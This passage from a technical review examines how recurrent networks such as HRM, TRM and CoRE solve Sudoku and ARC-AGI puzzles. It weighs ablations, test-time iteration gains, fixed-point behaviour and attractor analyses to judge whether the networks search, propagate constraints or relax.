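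Deeper boards took longer. Salvatori and Forasassi ran the network for 1,500 sweeps and recorded the sweep from which each board stayed correct to the end. The rank correlation between that sweep and chain depth was 0.85, where 1 would mean the boards fell in the same order on both measures. The network was still solving additional hard boards after 500 sweeps. Salvatori and Forasassi say the relaxation behaves as if it carried out the deductions one after another.

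If so, relaxation and propagation can both describe the same run, because the state moves downhill on an energy and the time it takes depends on the length of the chain of forced moves. The result fits search less well, because a search's running time would depend mostly on wrong guesses, which chain depth doesn't count. However, nearly nine in ten boards in this test set require no guessing, so even a network that could search would rarely need to.

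The correlation leaves out unsolved boards. In a single run, the network solved 68.2% of all boards but only 18% of those with a depth of at least 15, so the deep boards in the comparison are the minority that the network solved, and they may be unusually easy in other ways. Deep boards also tend to have few givens, and a state might settle more slowly on such boards for reasons unrelated to deduction. Comparing boards with the same number of givens but different depths would remove this second problem.

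A second version of the network runs a series of complete relaxations, called stages, each of which receives the previous stage's answer. With a tenth of the parameters, it solved 85.7% of the boards and 45% of the deepest group. The correlation between chain depth and the stage at which it solved a board was only 0.32, which shows that the correlation depends heavily on the unit of counting.

This version may still be deducing. It solved 80% of the boards in its first stage, which contains 600 solver iterations, so any chain of deductions on those boards finished before the second stage. Likewise, each TRM step contains 21 network calls, so TRM could propagate within steps even if its step count correlated only weakly with chain depth.

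Salvatori and Forasassi also prove that the relaxation has only one possible end point if every map in the loop brings states closer together. Their standard 9 × 9 model doesn't meet this condition, because they train it so that some small changes to the state grow by about a quarter per sweep. The model may therefore have several stable states, and every run starts from zero.

### Training on easy boards only

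If a network has learned a procedure that it can repeat, extra steps should help on boards harder than any it trained on. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*. They trained networks for 16 steps on boards with 16, 28 or 40 blank cells, using 800 boards of each kind and no augmentation. They then tested the networks on boards with up to 56 blanks, for up to 128 steps.

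The main network from Viakhirev and colleagues, CoRE, mixes the cells' states along rows, columns and boxes, so it has the constraint graph built in. It also adds the puzzle to the state again before each update (extra input injection). Its training includes a fixed-point objective, which penalizes ‖z(T) − z(T−1)‖, how far the state moves in the last training step T. The table shows their results for CoRE with single components removed and for their reimplementation of TRM. The harder boards come from the first difficulty level beyond the training range, and any legal completion counts as correct.

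| Network | Solved, training difficulty | Harder boards, 16 steps | Harder boards, best number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRE | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Without mixing along rows, columns and boxes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Without extra input injection | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Without the fixed-point objective | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Without deep supervision | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| TRM-style | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

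Without the constraint graph, CoRE couldn't solve even boards like those it trained on. The graph therefore makes it much easier for the network to learn from 2,400 boards, but this result can't show what the graph contributes to later steps, because the network without it hadn't learned enough for later steps to improve on. The TRM-style network has no such graph and still improved from 0.14 to 0.21 with more steps, so the graph isn't necessary for gains from extra steps.

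Removing the fixed-point objective is more informative, because the network still solved every board of the kind it had trained on. However, its state no longer settled, and its accuracy on harder boards fell almost to zero. Viakhirev and colleagues measured the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is negative if two nearly equal states move closer together as the network runs and positive if they move apart. It was −0.06 for CoRE and +0.10 without the objective.

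The state itself has to settle, not just the decoded answer. When Viakhirev and colleagues penalised only changes in the decoded answer, the network solved none of the harder boards. When they gave the pull toward a fixed point 20 times its usual weight, the network kept perfect accuracy on its training boards but again solved none of the harder ones. Training with augmented boards reduced the score from 0.34 to 0.05, even though the state still settled. EqR, one of the architectures they compared, includes a penalty of this kind by default, and its score rose from 0.14 to 0.34 only after they removed it. A settled state thus seems necessary for the gain on Sudoku but far from sufficient, and the objective is only one way to produce it.

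Palm and colleagues found that convergence requires a loss at every step, but in an ablation, CoRE did at least as well without this deep supervision. This is probably because its fixed-point objective already rewarded the network for reaching a stable state.

### Four criteria and a guarantee

Viakhirev and colleagues propose four criteria for useful extra steps, which they label R1 to R4. CoRE meets all of them on Sudoku:

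| Criterion | Requirement | CoRE on Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | On boards harder than those in training, accuracy rises with steps beyond the trained number | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| R2 | Harder boards take longer to reach their final answer, and that answer is right | From 2.8 steps on the easiest boards to 19.6 on the hardest |
| R3 | The right digits move up the network's ranking gradually | Their rank falls steadily from 0.33 to 0.05, where 0 is the top |
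| R4 | Further steps neither change nor damage the answer | No loss of accuracy at 128 steps |

R1 excludes networks that solve hard boards only because those boards resemble training boards, since extra steps wouldn't help such networks. R2 includes correctness because almost any state keeps changing for longer on a harder input, whether or not it is approaching the solution. R3 excludes networks that produce the answer at once and then only polish it.

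Viakhirev and colleagues state that meeting the four criteria doesn't identify the algorithm. Propagation meets them all on boards that its rules can solve, but relaxation also meets them if the state moves smoothly toward the right configuration. A backtracking solver that displayed its trial digits would fail R3, because the right digits would drop in the ranking whenever it tried a wrong one. But it could pass if it kept its trials in a part of the state that the decoder ignores.

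For R4 they also prove when an answer is safe from further steps. Let δ(t) be the distance the state moves in step t, and let L(t) = δ(t) + δ(t+1) + … be the length of the whole path still ahead. Let μ be the margin, the distance that the state can move in any direction before the decoded answer changes. Then the answer at step t is final if

L(t) < μ

The proof is that no later state can be further from the start of its path than the path's length, so the state never gets far enough to change the answer.

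The condition applies to the entire remaining path, so a small current step isn't enough. Suppose the state moves 0.1 in the current step and each step is 10% shorter than the last. The remaining path is then 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, so the margin has to be more than ten times the current step. If the steps shrink more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the path has no finite length and the proposition gives no guarantee. An answer that has stopped changing doesn't show that the network has finished either, because the state can drift at a constant speed and leave the answer the same for a thousand steps before it flips.

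Viakhirev and colleagues examined 164 networks, across several tasks, that had learned their training task reasonably well. None of the 17 networks whose states settled lost more than 0.004 in accuracy when run for extra steps. Losses exceeded 0.1 in 22% of the networks whose states drifted apart and in 30% of those in between.

The proposition applies equally to right and wrong answers, because a state can settle inside a wide margin around a wrong answer. It also holds regardless of how the state settled, since completed propagation, successful search and finished relaxation all end in a state that stops changing.

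### Boards with several legal answers

Viakhirev and colleagues made their boards by blanking random cells of a full grid, without checking that only one solution remained. Half of the boards with 40 blanks have a unique solution, but only 5.9% do at the first harder level and none do at the hardest. They therefore count any legal completion as correct. At the first harder level, CoRE's completion matched the original grid on only 6.2% of boards.

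Given these shares, boards with a unique solution can account for at most 0.059 of the 0.15 that CoRE gained from extra steps. The rest, at least 0.09 or three fifths of the gain, must come from boards with several legal answers. Sound propagation can't finish such a board, for the same reason that it can't finish the empty 2 × 2 grid, so the network must also choose between answers. It might do so by search, or by a simple tie-break followed by ordinary propagation.

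Viakhirev and colleagues acknowledge that completing such boards is partly a different skill from deduction. They argue that CoRE solves nearly all of the boards with a unique solution, since the two totals, 6.2% and 5.9%, are close. But some of the matches could be lucky guesses on boards with several solutions. They also write that every baseline scored zero, although their own TRM-style network reached 0.21. Finally, they point to a task without this ambiguity, finding which nodes of a small network can be reached from a starting node. CoRE solved 92% of the harder cases in 16 steps, but more steps didn't improve the result. The rise from 0.19 to 0.34 is real, but it is weaker evidence of learned deduction than it first appears.

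Boards with several solutions are also a good test of the recurrent relational network. *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trained copy solved 96% of boards with one solution but fewer than 25% of boards with several. Additional solutions generally make a board easier for a backtracking solver, because fewer guesses lead to a dead end. They can make it harder for a procedure that weighs the digits separately in each cell, because it can blend two legal solutions into an illegal one. The network had trained only on boards with unique solutions, so a learned search might also have failed on the unfamiliar boards. Even so, this result is stronger evidence against search in that network than its high scores elsewhere are for any explanation.

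### What the graph leaves open

The graph determines which cells can exchange information in one step, and all three accounts are compatible with the same connections. For relaxation, a cell needs its neighbours' current digits so that it can switch to a digit with fewer conflicts, and one round of messages can supply them. Backtracking needs more, because each cell would have to store whether its digit depends on a guess, and a contradiction would have to be signalled to every cell whose digit does. But a signal can cross this graph in two steps, and Palm and colleagues' network has about a hundred numbers per cell in which to store this information.

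Results from other networks also show that two networks with identical connections can differ greatly in what they solve. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent relational network with 32,000 parameters on Sudoku-Extreme, and it solved 13.2% of the test puzzles. They then applied TRM's methods to a network of the same size on the same graph: deep supervision, gradients through only part of the run, and a separate state for the current answer. With random noise added after each supervision step, this network solved 98.2% in single runs. The comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered. The 13.2% also comes from a copy with a sixth of the original recurrent relational network's parameters.

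Conversely, a network can solve Sudoku without a built-in constraint graph. *Matrix Shuffle-Exchange Networks for Hard 2D Tasks* (2020) reports 96.6% on Sudokus with 17 to 34 givens, using a network that receives the board as a plain grid. The network trained with 10 steps and ran for 30 at test time. This mix of boards is easier than the 17-given puzzles on which Palm and colleagues also reached 96.6%, but gains from running more steps than in training don't seem to depend on built-in constraints.

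The training loss also doesn't determine whether these networks learn to propagate. Each network trains toward one label per board, and a loss at every step rewards any process that reaches this label early and stays there. The loss also discourages a network from showing guesses in its outputs, whether or not it guesses internally. Suppose a cell has two equally likely candidates. An even split between them gives a loss of −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Putting 99% on one candidate as a trial gives a loss of 0.01 when the trial is right and 4.61 when it is wrong, an average of 2.31.

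Palm and colleagues considered a related worry, that a loss at every step might teach the network a greedy method that gets stuck. They replied that the network could keep its current best answer in a small part of the state and run a non-greedy procedure in the rest. If it did, its decoded probabilities could still narrow smoothly toward the solution, as they would under propagation.

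## How much of the gain comes from iterating at test time?

Before asking what the extra steps in HRM and TRM compute, we need to know how much accuracy they add. Neither model has a built-in constraint graph, and both differ from a one-pass network in several ways. Training with a loop may produce better weights, which would help even on the first step. Running more steps at test time may also improve the answer. On ARC, the vote over altered copies of each task and the learned task embeddings also contribute.

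Search, propagation and relaxation are explanations of what happens during a run, so only the gain from steps at test time can help us choose between them. The cleanest way to measure that gain is to keep one trained network fixed and vary only the number of steps. Most published ablations train a new network for each condition, which mixes the effect on training with the effect at test time.

### Loops in training and loops at test time

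In August 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested HRM's components one at a time. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32% of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with about 40% of the public ones, and 2% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. ARC Prize considered the drop on ARC-AGI-1 large but within normal variation. The ablations use the public tasks and allow two attempts.

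ARC Prize varied the maximum number of steps, using the same number in training and at test time. Going from one step to two raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites the doubling as a rise from 19% to 39% and attributes it to deep supervision.

Another test kept the outer loop but replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size. For this comparison, Jolicoeur-Martineau quotes accuracies of 35.7% with a single forward pass per step and 39.0% with HRM's hierarchical recursion. Part of this small gap may come from HRM's extra computation per step. Accuracy fell when ARC Prize either increased or decreased the number of module updates within a step.

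Most of the rise from 19% to 39% appears to come from training with more steps rather than running more steps at test time. To separate the two effects, ARC Prize took an HRM trained with up to 16 steps and ran it with 1, 4, 8 or 16. With one step at test time, it scored more than 15 points higher than an HRM that was both trained and run with one step. Both networks do the same amount of computation on a test puzzle, so this difference comes entirely from training. If 19% is the score of the network trained with one step, the network trained with up to 16 steps reaches about 34% or more on its first step, and its remaining 15 steps account for at most about 5 of the 20 points.

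Nobody has established why training with a loop improves the first step. The loop may turn each puzzle into several training problems, because the same weights have to produce the right answer from the initial state and from every later state the network reaches. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that recursion reduces overfitting compared with a larger, deeper network, but offers no theory to explain it.

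### Task labels and votes

HRM does much of the work of solving ARC tasks outside its iteration loop. According to ARC Prize, the model receives one input grid and an identifier, which selects the embedding for the task and its particular rotation or recolouring. It receives the demonstration pairs only in training, and it can't attempt a task whose identifier wasn't in its training data.

HRM therefore works out the rule of a task during training. ARC Prize compares this to writing a small program for each task into the weights by gradient descent. To see how much HRM learns from other tasks, ARC Prize trained it on only the 400 evaluation tasks, without the 560 additional tasks. HRM still solved 31%, compared with 41% in the original paper. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize again said that refinement loops matter mainly during training.

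This limits the kind of search HRM could do on ARC. A person facing an unfamiliar ARC task might think of several rules and check each one against the demonstrations. Because the demonstrations aren't part of HRM's input, it can't make that check at test time, except against whatever its weights have retained. Its steps can only help it apply an already learned rule to a new grid.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, ran similar tests on TRM. They used the trained network that ARC Prize had published to verify TRM's score, and evaluated it on the 400 public tasks with one attempt each:

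| Condition | ARC-AGI-1 solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Vote over 1,000 altered copies | 40.00 |
| One unaltered copy, no vote | 29.25 |
| Vote, with a blank identifier | 0.00 |
| Vote, with a random identifier | 0.00 |
| Vote after the first recursion step | 38.25 |
| Vote at the trained depth | 40.50 |
| Vote beyond the trained depth | 40.50 |

We should expect these zeros if the identifier is the network's only information about which rule to apply. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier works like a key for retrieving a task-specific program, which the small recursive network then executes. They call this a hypothesis because they didn't examine the network's internal states.

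Voting adds 10.75 points. ARC Prize found that augmentation at test time had little impact on HRM, but it reduced the number of copies in the vote, while Roye-Azar and colleagues removed the vote altogether. The two results could both hold if a fairly small vote captures most of the benefit. ARC Prize found augmentation more important in training, where 300 altered copies of each task worked nearly as well as 1,000, and 30 came within 4% of the best score.

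Roye-Azar and colleagues also trained two new TRMs briefly, one with augmentation and one without. After 2,500 updates, about 0.3% of a full training run, the augmented network produced a correct answer within 1,000 samples on 1.63% of tasks, but never on its first attempt. The other network scored 0.38% on both measures. Augmentation might make a network produce more varied answers, which could later make voting more useful, but these percentages represent only a handful of tasks.

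As with restarts, the program around the network compares the answers, so we can't use the gain from voting to judge whether the latent state compares alternatives during a run.

### One TRM checkpoint, step by step

The lower rows of the table come from a test that changes only the depth of recursion. Roye-Azar and colleagues decoded an answer after each recursion step and took the vote at that depth. Accuracy was 38.25% after the first step, 40.38% after the second, 40.13% after the third and 40.50% after the fourth, which is the trained depth. It didn't change when they continued to six steps.

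The total gain of 2.25 points is nine tasks out of 400, while the two measurements of the full procedure, 40.00% and 40.50%, differ by two tasks. Roye-Azar and colleagues conclude that recursion in this network is effectively shallow, because the first step produces most of the final answer and the rest make minor corrections. They restrict the claim to this checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) on ARC-AGI-1, and say that depth might matter more for other versions of TRM or other tasks.

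Their recursion steps may not be steps of the outer loop. They write that this checkpoint has four "latent cycles" and that the strongest TRM has six, but six is the number of memory updates within one of TRM's cycles, whereas its outer loop runs for 16 steps. Their curve may therefore show what happens within a single outer-loop step. If so, ARC Prize's test of HRM, which clearly varied the outer loop, is the better evidence about how outer-loop steps affect performance on ARC.

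The vote may also hide some of the improvement. Suppose that on some task the network solves 60% of the altered copies after the first step and 90% after the last. The majority answer is correct both times, so the vote shows no gain. Accuracy on single, unaltered grids after each step would show the improvement, but Roye-Azar and colleagues report it only for the complete run.

Despite these reservations, the HRM and TRM results both indicate that a network trained with a loop gets most of its ARC score early in the run. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that extra steps improve ARC results very little.

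### What TRM's ablations can show

Jolicoeur-Martineau ran the most detailed ablations on Sudoku, changing one part of TRM at a time and retraining it. The table omits two ablations described earlier, which restored attention and the one-step gradient.

| Version of TRM | Sudoku-Extreme solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 87.4 |
| HRM's method of learning when to halt | 86.1 |
| Separate networks for memory and answer | 82.4 |
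| No averaging of the weights during training | 79.9 |
| Four layers, with half as many memory updates | 79.5 |
| A separate memory for each of the six updates | 77.6 |
| Two cycles of two memory updates per step | 73.7 |
| One state instead of two | 71.9 |

The full model uses a running average of its recent weights, which stabilises training on small datasets. Removing this average lowers the score by 7.5 points, even though the network still performs the same sequence of operations on each puzzle. A loss of several points in this table therefore doesn't prove that the missing part did something important during a run.

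The largest losses come from shortening the recursion within each step and from merging the two states. In a separate series, Jolicoeur-Martineau varied the amount of recursion per step more widely. TRM solved 63.2% with one cycle of two memory updates, 81.9% with two cycles of four, and 87.4% with the standard three cycles of six. With four cycles of eight, its score fell to 84.2%. HRM's score rose from 46.4% at the lowest setting to 62.3% at the best.

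Recursion within a step makes a difference of about 24 points for TRM on Sudoku, compared with 3.3 for HRM on ARC. This suggests that longer computation helps much more on Sudoku than on ARC. But Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a new network for each setting, so some of the gain may come from better weights, as in ARC Prize's tests. None of TRM's ablations changes only the number of outer steps at test time.

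Attention also lowers accuracy on Sudoku but raises it on ARC-AGI. TRM-MLP, the variant without attention, solves 29.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 2.4% of ARC-AGI-2, while the attention variant solves 44.6% and 7.8%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that the MLP has too much capacity for large grids. An ablation result on one benchmark may therefore not carry over to the other.

Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that two states help because a network with only one has to store its current answer and its working in the same vectors. A second state might also help with search by holding candidates that the network hasn't yet put in its answer. TRM's training recipe benefits from the second state, but strong Sudoku performance doesn't require it. The simplified successor to TRM by Glass and colleagues has a single state and solves 91.2% of puzzles in 16 steps.

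In a failed experiment relevant to relaxation, Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced TRM's fixed number of updates with a solver that iterates until the state reaches a fixed point. Training became slower and the network did worse on new puzzles, which the paper took as a sign that reaching a fixed point isn't essential. However, the paper gives no scores for this attempt, and the solver changed training as well as the test-time run. The result also contrasts with that of CoRE, which lost almost all its accuracy on harder boards without its fixed-point objective. So far, the evidence doesn't show whether TRM needs its state to reach a fixed point.

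### Looped and one-pass networks on Sudoku

Rodrigues and Kang compared HRM with four other networks on 500 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. They trained the four themselves, on the same data and with roughly as many parameters as HRM. The recurrent Transformer applies a block of eight layers to a single state 16 times, and the Universal Transformer is a closely related design that also shares weights between steps. The plain Transformer has eight layers and runs once. The GRU, an older type of recurrent network, reads through the cells in sequence but doesn't go back to revise them. The table shows each network at its best checkpoint:

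| Network | Steps | Cells right (%) | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Transformer | 16 | 81.4 | 51.4 |
| Universal Transformer | 16 | 80.7 | 48.4 |
| Plain Transformer | 1 | 61.0 | 0.4 |
| GRU | 1 | 49.6 | 0.0 |

Rodrigues and Kang contrast the looped networks, which improve steadily over 16 steps, with the plain Transformer and the GRU, whose lines are flat. Those lines must be flat because the two networks produce only one answer. The informative result is the improvement within each looped network, where the weights stay the same and only the number of steps changes.

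The difference in final scores also reflects depth. Sixteen passes through eight layers make 128 layers, compared with eight for the plain Transformer. Wang and colleagues tried enlarging an ordinary Transformer on the full Sudoku collection. Widening it didn't help, and adding layers improved the score only up to a point well short of perfect, while HRM came close to perfect. So depth alone probably doesn't explain the loop's advantage. But HRM also had a loss after every step. A fairer control would be a stack of 128 separate layers with a loss after every eighth, which would show whether reusing the same weights matters.

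The recurrent Transformer, which has one state and no hierarchy, scored slightly higher than HRM on whole puzzles. With 500 puzzles, a score near 50% is uncertain by about four points either way. Rodrigues and Kang used the published HRM without retraining it, but for the other networks they report the checkpoint that did best on the test puzzles. The choice of checkpoint matters a great deal, since the recurrent Transformer solved only 25.4% two epochs after its best result. The comparison gives no reason to think that the hierarchy helps, but it can't show that the two designs are equally good.

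Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, reached a similar result by removing HRM's slow module and doubling the fast one to eight layers. The new network did as well as HRM or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Ge and colleagues describe it as a version of HRM, and it keeps HRM's repeated steps. They also call it equivalent to a plain Transformer, but that applies only within each step, so it doesn't contradict the 0.4% in the table.

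These results weaken Wang and colleagues' idea that HRM searches by dividing the work between a slow and a fast module. If a network without this division does equally well, the division isn't needed to solve the puzzles. A network with a single state could still search in some other way.

### How many steps does a Sudoku need?

Ge and colleagues also varied the number of steps a trained HRM ran on Sudoku. They either gave every puzzle the same number or used the halting head to determine when to stop, with two stopping rules and a range of thresholds. Running all the steps gave the best accuracy, so learned halting saved computation without improving the answers. Yet the network solved some puzzles, including difficult ones, within two to four steps.

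They found this surprising because people usually solve a Sudoku through many small deductions. They explain it by comparing HRM to a consistency model, an image generator that needs only a few steps because it learns to turn any noisy version of a picture directly into the clean one. HRM similarly learns to turn any intermediate state into the final answer. The main difference is that a consistency model trains on pictures with artificial noise, while HRM trains on states it produced itself.

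Denoising is a trained form of relaxation, so the comparison makes relaxation a natural description of HRM. But it compares only training methods, and a network that learns to reach the answer from any starting state might do so by smoothing out errors or by applying the rules of Sudoku. Either would lower the loss.

Each HRM step also passes the puzzle through 24 layers, so two to four steps amount to 48 to 96 layers. If the network can complete a round of deductions in a few layers, four steps would be enough for a chain of 20 or more rounds. A search that tried one candidate per step would be harder to fit, since *tdoku* backtracks 22 times on an average Sudoku-Extreme puzzle. HRM would need to test several candidates within a step or in parallel, or use stronger deduction rules than *tdoku* and so make fewer guesses. The puzzles that HRM solves in two to four steps may also be ones on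 which *tdoku* rarely backtracks.

Ge and colleagues ask whether HRM is truly recurrent or works like a very deep feed-forward network. For a fixed number of steps, the two compute the same thing, because we can write out the loop as a stack of layers with identical weights. They differ when the network runs for more steps than it did in training, which a fixed stack can't do. On Sudoku, Glass and colleagues' successor to TRM keeps solving more puzzles at four times its trained budget, whereas the TRM checkpoint on ARC gained nothing beyond its trained depth.

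There is therefore much more gain to explain on Sudoku than on ARC. In the ARC checkpoint, all the steps after the first together remove less than 4% of the failures, lowering the unsolved share from 61.75% to 59.5%. Whether those steps search or propagate constraints, they contribute nine tasks. On Sudoku, running Glass and colleagues' network for 64 steps instead of 8 removes more than three quarters of the failures, with no vote, no task identifier and no change to the weights.

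## Does an answer form gradually or in one jump?

On a Sudoku that takes many steps, correct digits should appear round by round under propagation, errors should decline gradually under relaxation, and wrong digits should come and go under search until the right ones turn up. Ren and Liu examined single runs of HRM in a paper released in January 2026 and revised in March. They found that the answer often arrives in one jump, and concluded that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning.

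### Smooth averages, sudden solutions

Ren and Liu averaged the loss over all test puzzles at each step. The average fell smoothly along the run, and fell faster the longer they had trained the network. On single hard puzzles, however, the loss dropped quickly to a fairly low value and stayed there for many steps. In some runs it then suddenly fell to zero, and in others it never left the plateau. Ren and Liu call the sudden drop "grokking", a word researchers otherwise use for networks that suddenly generalise after long training.

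The two observations are compatible. Suppose that puzzle i has a loss of cᵢ until the network solves it at step Tᵢ, and a loss of zero from then on. The average over N puzzles at step t is

L(t) = (1/N) Σ cᵢ, summed over the puzzles with Tᵢ > t

If all the plateaus have the same height, the average is that height times the share of puzzles still unsolved. With 1,000 puzzles and plateaus at 0.3, a fall in the average from 0.15 to 0.12 means only that another 100 puzzles have jumped. Puzzles that each improved a little at every step could produce the same curve.

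Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as refining its solution monotonically, and they support this with smooth error curves and interventions on the latent state. The curves have this problem too, because they average cell errors over 500 puzzles and would look much the same if every answer formed in one jump.

We can avoid the problem by lining up the runs before averaging them. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this for the attention and MLP variants of TRM on 1,000 hard Sudokus, counting steps forward and backward from the moment each puzzle was first solved. Among puzzles that took more than 16 steps, the latent state moved at a roughly constant rate before the solution, made an unusually large move at the solving step, and then nearly stopped.

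In the MLP variant, the scratch memory moved about as much in the last eight steps before the solution as in the eight before those, so its motion did not indicate that a solution was near. Krishna and colleagues found that the part of the state that holds the answer moved much more at the solving step than at many earlier steps that also changed the decoded grid. The large move is therefore not explained just by the grid changing, which it must do at the solving step by definition. The jump thus appears in hundreds of runs of a second model, as well as in Ren and Liu's examples.

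### Four kinds of run

To see what the state does on a plateau, Ren and Liu plotted each run on a plane formed by its first two principal components, the two directions in which the latent states vary most. They distinguished four kinds of run:

| Kind of run | What the latent state does | Decoded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches the solution within a few steps and stays there | Right |
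| Non-trivial success | Lingers around one point for many steps, then leaps in a new direction | Right soon after the leap |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates | Wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | Settles at a fixed point | Wrong |

In the last kind, the state has reached a spurious fixed point. Ren and Liu think such points also explain the second kind, in which the state stays near a wrong answer before moving away. They consider these points the main reason HRM solves only about 55% of Sudoku-Extreme.

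They illustrate each kind with one run and don't say how common it is. Later measurements suggest that failed runs often don't settle. Rodrigues and Kang followed HRM on 200 puzzles, of which it solved 93. In the solved runs, the size of the change between steps fell from about 3.0 to 0.09. The failed runs kept oscillating and were still widely scattered at the last step. They present this as a quantitative counterpart to the spurious attractors, but a run that keeps oscillating better fits the description of a trivial failure. Since Rodrigues and Kang describe the failed runs as a group, some may have settled.

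The same question arises for TRM. When Krishna and colleagues stopped its unsolved runs after 512 steps, the state was typically still changing substantially. But a state can be trapped without coming to rest if it circles inside a region it can't leave. The evidence for traps in this wider sense is better than the evidence that most failures end at a wrong fixed point.

The plots can also hide changes in the state. HRM's slow state has 512 numbers for each of 81 cells, more than 41,000 in total. Rodrigues and Kang averaged these over the cells and then projected the result onto two components, which capture 57% of the variance left after averaging. A state that moves steadily in one of the discarded directions looks motionless in such a plot. Averaging also hides a change that affects only a few cells, and a hard deduction in one corner of the board might produce such a change.

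### Rival attractors and the conflict count

Ren and Liu examined one non-trivial success by starting HRM from many points on the plane. From points nearer the state with the right answer, HRM reached that answer in one or two steps. From points nearer the state where the original run had stalled, it stayed stuck for a large and variable number of steps, or for the whole run. A clear boundary separated the two regions. Ren and Liu call the two states rival attractors and say the pattern is ubiquitous among non-trivial successes.

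This is better evidence than the shape of a projected path, because each starting point is a full latent state and the network actually runs from it. But the plane is a thin slice of a very large space, and the boundary could look quite different elsewhere. The quick finishes also don't show that HRM could have solved the original puzzle in two steps, because a state close to the right attractor may already contain most of the answer.

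Why would a wrong answer attract the state? Ren and Liu suggest that HRM's steps implicitly lower some measure of how bad the current grid is. The measure can't depend on the solution, which HRM doesn't have at test time. Their candidate counts repeated digits:

E(ŷ) = Σ over units u Σ over digits d of max(0, count(d, u) − 1)

The units are the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and count(d, u) is the number of times digit d occurs in unit u. A row with three 7s adds 2 to E. Two 7s that share both a row and a box add 1 for the row and 1 for the box. E is zero only if the grid is a legal Sudoku. E doesn't depend on the clues, so it would also be zero for a legal grid in which a clue had been overwritten. If the clues are intact and the puzzle has one solution, E is positive for every wrong grid.

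Ren and Liu decoded a grid at points across the plane and computed E for each. The wrong attractor lay in a shallow local minimum. Along the straight line from there to the right attractor, E first rose slightly and then dropped to zero. A procedure that only accepts a lower E would therefore stay at the wrong attractor, like the one-cell-at-a-time relaxation that got stuck in the five-cell example. They add that it would be premature to say HRM runs an optimisation algorithm on E.

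The rules of Sudoku can produce such a ridge by themselves, which is another reason for caution. In the five-cell example, the wrong filling A = 1, B = 1, C = 4, D = 3 and E = 2 has a conflict count of 1. The right filling, A = 2, B = 3, C = 1, D = 4 and E = 3, has a count of 0. If only A and B have switched to their right digits, A clashes with E in row 1 and B clashes with D in row 2, so the count rises to 2. A mixture of two nearly consistent grids will often break more rules than either grid does, so we should expect a ridge between them whatever procedure the network follows.

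The walk by sideways moves connected these same two fillings without ever raising the count, so a ridge on the straight line between them doesn't mean that every route crosses one. HRM's leap could follow a similar route.

Finally, E is a whole number that changes only when a decoded digit does, so between those changes it has no slope for the latent state to follow. If HRM does lower something like E, it must be a smoother quantity, perhaps one based on the probabilities of the digits. So far, the evidence linking the attractors to the conflict count is mainly a plot around a single pair of attractors.

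### Boards with one blank cell

Ren and Liu found that HRM can fail even on very easy Sudoku boards. They blanked one row or one cell of a complete grid and gave the board to an HRM trained only on Sudoku-Extreme. Each blank cell on such a board has one remaining candidate, so one round of naked singles completes it. HRM often found the answer in its first steps and then changed it to a wrong one. It kept a stable answer on only about 75% of these boards. In rarer cases it was wrong at every step, even with one cell to fill. The architecture doesn't protect the clues, so HRM can overwrite those too.

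On Sudoku-Extreme's test puzzles, by contrast, HRM keeps its correct answers. Ren and Liu attribute the difference to the training set, which contains no easy puzzles. The network receives a nearly finished board only when one of its own earlier steps produces it, which rarely happens until late in training. They compare this to training an image generator on pure noise and clean pictures with nothing in between.

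To fix these failures, Ren and Liu added several easier copies of each training puzzle, with a random portion of the blanks filled in from the solution. An HRM trained on this mixture no longer failed on the simple boards or drifted away from correct answers. Its score on Sudoku-Extreme rose from about 55% to 59.9%. The paths in the projection were now nearly identical for puzzles with different digits but the same blank cells, which Ren and Liu took as a sign that the network had learned more general rules.

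The failures show that the original HRM hadn't learned naked singles as a rule that works on any board. They are equally strong evidence against clean constraint propagation and against search, since any competent backtracking solver would also fill the last cell at once. HRM had learned a computation fitted to boards like those in its training data.

The repair eliminated the instability on easy boards but raised the share of hard puzzles solved by only about five percentage points, so this instability can explain only a small part of HRM's failures on Sudoku-Extreme. Even that gain may have another cause, because adding easier puzzles also makes the training data more varied.

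### A board that improves in stages

The Universal Transformer in Sapunov's *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (April 2026) seems to show the opposite pattern. It applies a single Transformer layer up to 18 times, and the 81 Sudoku cells can read from and write to a few extra vectors called memory tokens. After training on the full Sudoku collection of 3.8 million puzzles, its reliable versions solved about 57% of the test puzzles.

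In an appendix example with 23 clues and 58 blanks, the number of correct cells rises over the run from 31 to 53, 60, 74 and finally 81. Sapunov describes this as progressively filling in the cells.

The early boards don't look like partial solutions, however. The first one contains the 23 clues but only 8 correct digits in the 58 blanks, where random digits would give about 6. Its top row contains six 8s. The network fills every cell from the start and improves the board by replacing wrong digits, whereas a solver that used only naked and hidden singles would leave undecided cells empty. By Ren and Liu's formula, the number of conflicts falls from 102 on the first board to 43 on the second. This decline in errors across a complete grid resembles relaxation, although message passing would produce similar boards if we printed each cell's most likely digit.

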